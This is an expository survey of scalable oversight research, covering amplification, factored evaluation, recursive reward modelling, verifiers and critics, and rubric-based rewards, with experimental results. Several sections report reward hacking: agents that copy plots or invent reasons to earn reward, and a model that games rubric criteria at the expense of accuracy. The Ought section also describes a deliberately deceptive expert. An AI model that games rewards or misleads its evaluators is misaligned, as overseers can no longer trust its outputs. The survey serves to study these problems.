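Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two public transport systems. The expert might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. A copy of the model asked about construction costs could look for comparable projects and estimate how this one differs. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh future savings against immediate costs, and the model is supposed to learn these too. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from the copies' answers even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one alone.

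### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert.

| Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where it is after half the repeats, then do the other half | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
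| What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

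The model trained with iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question for each task, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

In the last task, the model learned to choose and to evaluate at the same time. To improve the model's choice of a first step, the program had the model estimate how far its current suggestion and an alternative each were from the destination, then kept the closer one. To find a distance, the program had the model choose a first step and estimate the distance from there. The model's choices and distance estimates therefore improved each other, although it could do neither at first. The process stayed grounded in facts because the program could look up whether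 two points were connected.

Christiano and colleagues point out that a program did the splitting, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split real questions this way.

### Splitting the evaluation instead of the task

In iterated amplification, the expert splits the task. Another approach is to let a model produce an answer by any method, then split the question of whether the answer is good. *What we do and why* (2019), by the non-profit research organisation Ought, calls these factored generation and factored evaluation. Ought began with experiments on the first and switched to the second in 2019. If the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, factored generation divides up the work of finding them, while factored evaluation divides up the work of deciding which of two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", is better.

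Ought gave several reasons for the change. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small steps. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing it. An evaluation can also serve as a reward, while a demonstration doesn't show how bad a different answer would be.

In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a music review but could read at most 650 characters of text. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Each of these also received two competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The number of questions grew quickly, and one evaluation used 42 sub-questions and 22 participants over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought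 reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related method called recursive reward modelling. A person first trains a simple agent by judging its results. A reward model learns to predict those judgements and supplies the agent's rewards. The person then uses this agent to help judge the results of a more capable agent, which in turn helps to judge the next. To train an agent to write novels, for example, the person could use assistants that do easier jobs than writing the novel, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop.

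The main difference from the 2018 experiments is that the new agent learns to maximise a reward instead of imitating combined answers. This makes omissions from the split more dangerous. If nobody checks whether the plot is original, an imitator has no particular reason to copy existing plots, but an agent that maximises reward will copy them if doing so raises its other scores. Leike and colleagues therefore say the split must cover every aspect of the result. They suggest having one agent propose a split and another look for what it leaves out.

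### How errors add up

These methods assume that hard judgements split into easier ones, that the answers can be recombined without losing anything important, and that errors don't compound. To see how errors could compound, suppose a judgement is right only if ten independent sub-answers are all right. If each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right 60% of the time. At 99% each, all ten are right 90% of the time. If each of the ten depends on ten further independent answers, all 100 are right 37% of the time at 99% accuracy, and less than 1% of the time at 95%.

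Not every judgement is this fragile. If a project's cost is the sum of ten similar items, and each estimate is off by about 10% at random, the total is off by only about 3%. Having several models answer each sub-question can also help. If three models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 99.3% of the time, and the majority answers to all ten sub-questions are right 93% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so using several copies helps much less.

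Iterated amplification has the same problem even though each round uses only one layer of sub-questions, because the model's answers may contain errors it learned in earlier rounds. Training could remove some random errors, since a model that learns the most common answer can be more accurate than its training data. But in the 2018 experiments, the model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was also slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. These losses were small enough that the model still learned the tasks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent.

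### What short pieces of evidence leave out

A later experiment by Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see part of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotes. Another expert added opposing quotes. Each judge saw only one step, such as a sub-claim and its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

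Ought's experiments used 24 true and 25 false claims. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges also had sub-claims and quotes, and the passing mark was chosen afterwards to avoid accepting false claims, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Three other ways of setting the passing mark gave between 55% and 67%. Wei Dai, commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive, and couldn't find any later update.

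In one case, the judges accepted a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. This was clear from several remarks throughout the review, but not from any short quote. In other cases, the judges failed to notice that the evidence for part of a claim was missing.

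True claims failed for similar reasons. One review implied that a film was good through a paragraph describing its scenes, but no single sentence showed much about its quality. Ought expected larger arguments to help because they leave room to explain such things. That may be right, but larger arguments also have more steps that can go wrong. If judges wrongly reject one valid step in five, an argument with four steps passes 41% of the time and one with ten steps passes 11% of the time.

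### Judgements that nobody can spell out

Some judgements may not split into sub-questions. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without knowing which signs led to that conclusion. Nobody can then write sub-questions about those signs, and people who answer questions about temperature and pulse may miss whatever the nurse noticed.

Online discussions of amplification often illustrate this objection with Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who wrote down many correct formulas without proofs. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether HCH could know everything Ramanujan knew by intuition. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined system in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. One reply is that Ramanujan probably didn't think wholly differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that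 can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too. This answers the objection only if people of that ability are available to imitate. It doesn't show that many less able people could reach the same conclusions by dividing up the work.

A better reply is that splitting a question doesn't require explaining every answer. The nurse's impression can be the answer to a sub-question, and others can decide how much to trust it by checking how often such impressions have proved right. A model can likewise acquire unexplained judgement by training on many outcomes, as the value networks of chess and Go programs do. Christiano and colleagues add that the trained model doesn't have to follow the steps used to produce its training data, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

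A good record is limited evidence, though. Someone's formulas may have been right every time anyone could check them and still be wrong in cases nobody can check. And if outcomes take decades to appear, or people can't agree on how to score them, there is no record to consult.

### The gap between noticing a flaw and stating it

A model may also have information that it doesn't put into words. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using models much less capable than today's. They trained each model to summarise texts, to say whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw.

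People who saw eight critiques written by the best model found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. When a summary contained a deliberately planted flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without help. The summaries' authors considered about the same share of critiques valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so the extra critiques weren't just complaints that people had accepted too readily.

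Saunders and colleagues then compared two ways of using the models to choose the better of two summaries. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary had a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The first method chose better summaries, and its advantage didn't shrink in larger models. So the models seemed to have information about quality that they couldn't state convincingly. Some of it may have been general signs of poor writing, which would be harder to state than particular flaws. A process that passes along only stated reasons would lose this information.

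### Training a proof writer and its checkers together

Later work trained models to state flaws accurately as well as to notice them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to fix the fact that models trained with rewards for correct final answers often approve incorrect proofs, even ones with obvious errors. This weakness is further evidence that learning to answer questions doesn't necessarily teach a model to judge answers.

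Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The closer this score was to a mathematician's, the higher the verifier's reward. But the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. They therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

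The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave these ratings itself, so they may overstate the improvement. Better explanations made the verifier's judgements easier to trust and use, but its scores became no more accurate.

A third part of the system, the proof generator, learned to write a proof and then assess it. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Its new reward was

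0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

The second term also counts whether the assessment's reasons hold up. The table shows the reward when they do.

| Proof | The generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 1 | 0 |

Admitting an error earns more than denying it, and fixing the error before finishing earns the most.

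As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers produced these by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and having the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. If enough checks confirmed a problem, the proof got the corresponding low score. If no problem was confirmed, it got a 1. This works because confirming a stated error is easier than finding one. A verifier that finds an error in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten independent attempts. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, more attempts won't help, and a proof with only that kind of error will enter the training data as correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks showed that its scores agreed well with experts'.

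The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 attempts, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore depend on a lot of computation as well as the training, but they show that a model's criticism of its own work can guide it to much better answers. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real errors in its proofs.

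### Critics that reason before giving a value

Reasoning in language also improves estimates of action values. The critics described earlier read a partial answer and immediately output a value, but Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained a critic that writes out its reasoning first. Its instructions give the solver's size and recent success rate. They tell the critic to judge how hard the problem is, infer the solver's ability from the text so far, look for progress or errors, and then rate the chance of success from 0 to 10.

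One argument for this design is that a critic that answers at once can perform only as many sequential steps as its network has layers, and some value functions probably need more. Written reasoning provides extra steps. The argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so it doesn't show that ordinary maths problems need those steps, but experiments also favour written reasoning. Shan and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Critics that reasoned in writing were more accurate at every size than those that answered at once. Their accuracy also improved with size, while the critics that answered at once stayed about equally inaccurate.

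The researchers also tested how often each critic gave its highest value to the best of several possible next steps.

| Possible steps | Random guessing | One-shot critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic is clearly better, but it still misses the best of eight steps two times out of three.

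Training on outcomes mattered more than general ability. The trained critic, with 8 billion parameters, had a mean squared error of 0.051, or a typical error of about 23 percentage points. GPT-5, given the same instructions, had a mean squared error of 0.129, or about 36 points. After the critic had learned to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning, but before it was trained on outcomes, its mean squared error was 0.137. GPT-5 was better at mathematics but had not learned how this particular solver tended to fail.

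The better critic led to a modestly better policy. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with a one-shot critic and 50.2% with GRPO, which uses no critic. Nearly all of the gain over the one-shot critic came from two of the six tests. Training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO, though the policy kept improving after the others had levelled off.

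### Rewards from a list of criteria

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as giving medical advice, developers increasingly split the judgement with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. A language model checks each criterion, and the usual reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had stronger models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, then used the rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared several kinds of reward on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

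| What the judge used to score answers during training | Result on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics helped even when they were written without a reference answer. HealthBench answers are marked with rubrics, which favours models trained with them, but these models also did better on multiple-choice science questions. Using the same list of general criteria for every question worked less well.

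In all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall score. This worked better than checking each criterion separately and adding up the weights. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. For example, an answer that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria scores 0.9 even if the one it fails is "does not recommend a fatal dose". *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives an answer no credit, whatever its other merits, once a check confirms a serious error. This avoids rewarding the fatal dose, but a single false alarm also removes all credit. An answer with no serious errors that must pass ten independent checks, each right 95% of the time, loses its credit about 40% of the time.

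Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether better checking of the parts improves the whole. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong model checking the criteria, and compared the checks with those of three leading models. With the weak checker, a growing share of the newly earned credit was undeserved. By the end of training, the three leading models all rejected 65% of it in medicine and 75% in science. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With the strong checker, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%.

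But accurate checks weren't enough. Leading models preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong checker to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded including something, and few penalised false or unnecessary statements. Mahmoud and colleagues used leading models rather than people for the overall judgements, so the preference could be partly specific to those models. Still, training improved what the rubric measured at the expense of other qualities, which is what Leike and colleagues warned about.

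### Decomposed and direct judgement compared

*Prosa* (2026) gives the usual argument for splitting a judgement: the judge must weigh many things at once to give a single score, while a narrow question is simpler to answer. Direct comparisons of the two methods have given mixed results.

*SESSE* (2026) used a judge's past errors to write sub-questions for comparing two answers. With capable judges, combining the sub-answers did not differ significantly in accuracy from having the judge reason and then give one overall verdict. The sub-questions took about 282 model calls per comparison instead of one, although capable judges did just as well with a fifth as many. The sub-questions did worse on reasoning and code, mainly because no set of narrow questions can replace running a program or following a derivation through.

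Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that the result can depend on which text the judge splits into claims. The judges compared an answer with a reference text and decided whether the reference supported it fully, partly or not at all. Some judged the answer as a whole. Others listed the answer's claims and looked for each in the reference, or listed the reference's claims and looked for each in the answer. In one dataset, half of the answers left out part of the reference and should have been marked as partly supported.

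| Judge | Judged as a whole | Split the answer | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer into claims made the judges worse because every claim could pass even if half of the content was missing. Splitting the reference reveals these omissions but uses 28–29% more tokens than judging the answer as a whole. Splitting both in one step was less accurate than splitting only the reference, so extra sub-questions can make the combined judgement worse. On a second dataset, where the bad answers contained common misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it as a whole.

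The large gains depend on a strict standard of completeness. Zhang created the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's points, and splitting the reference checks for almost exactly that. When Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand with a looser standard, judges that split the answer did only slightly better than judges that assessed it as a whole. Yu, Seedat and colleagues, in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, avoid choosing one standard by scoring separately whether an answer's statements are accurate and relevant and whether it covers what it should. Someone who needs a single verdict still has to decide how much an omission matters compared with an error.
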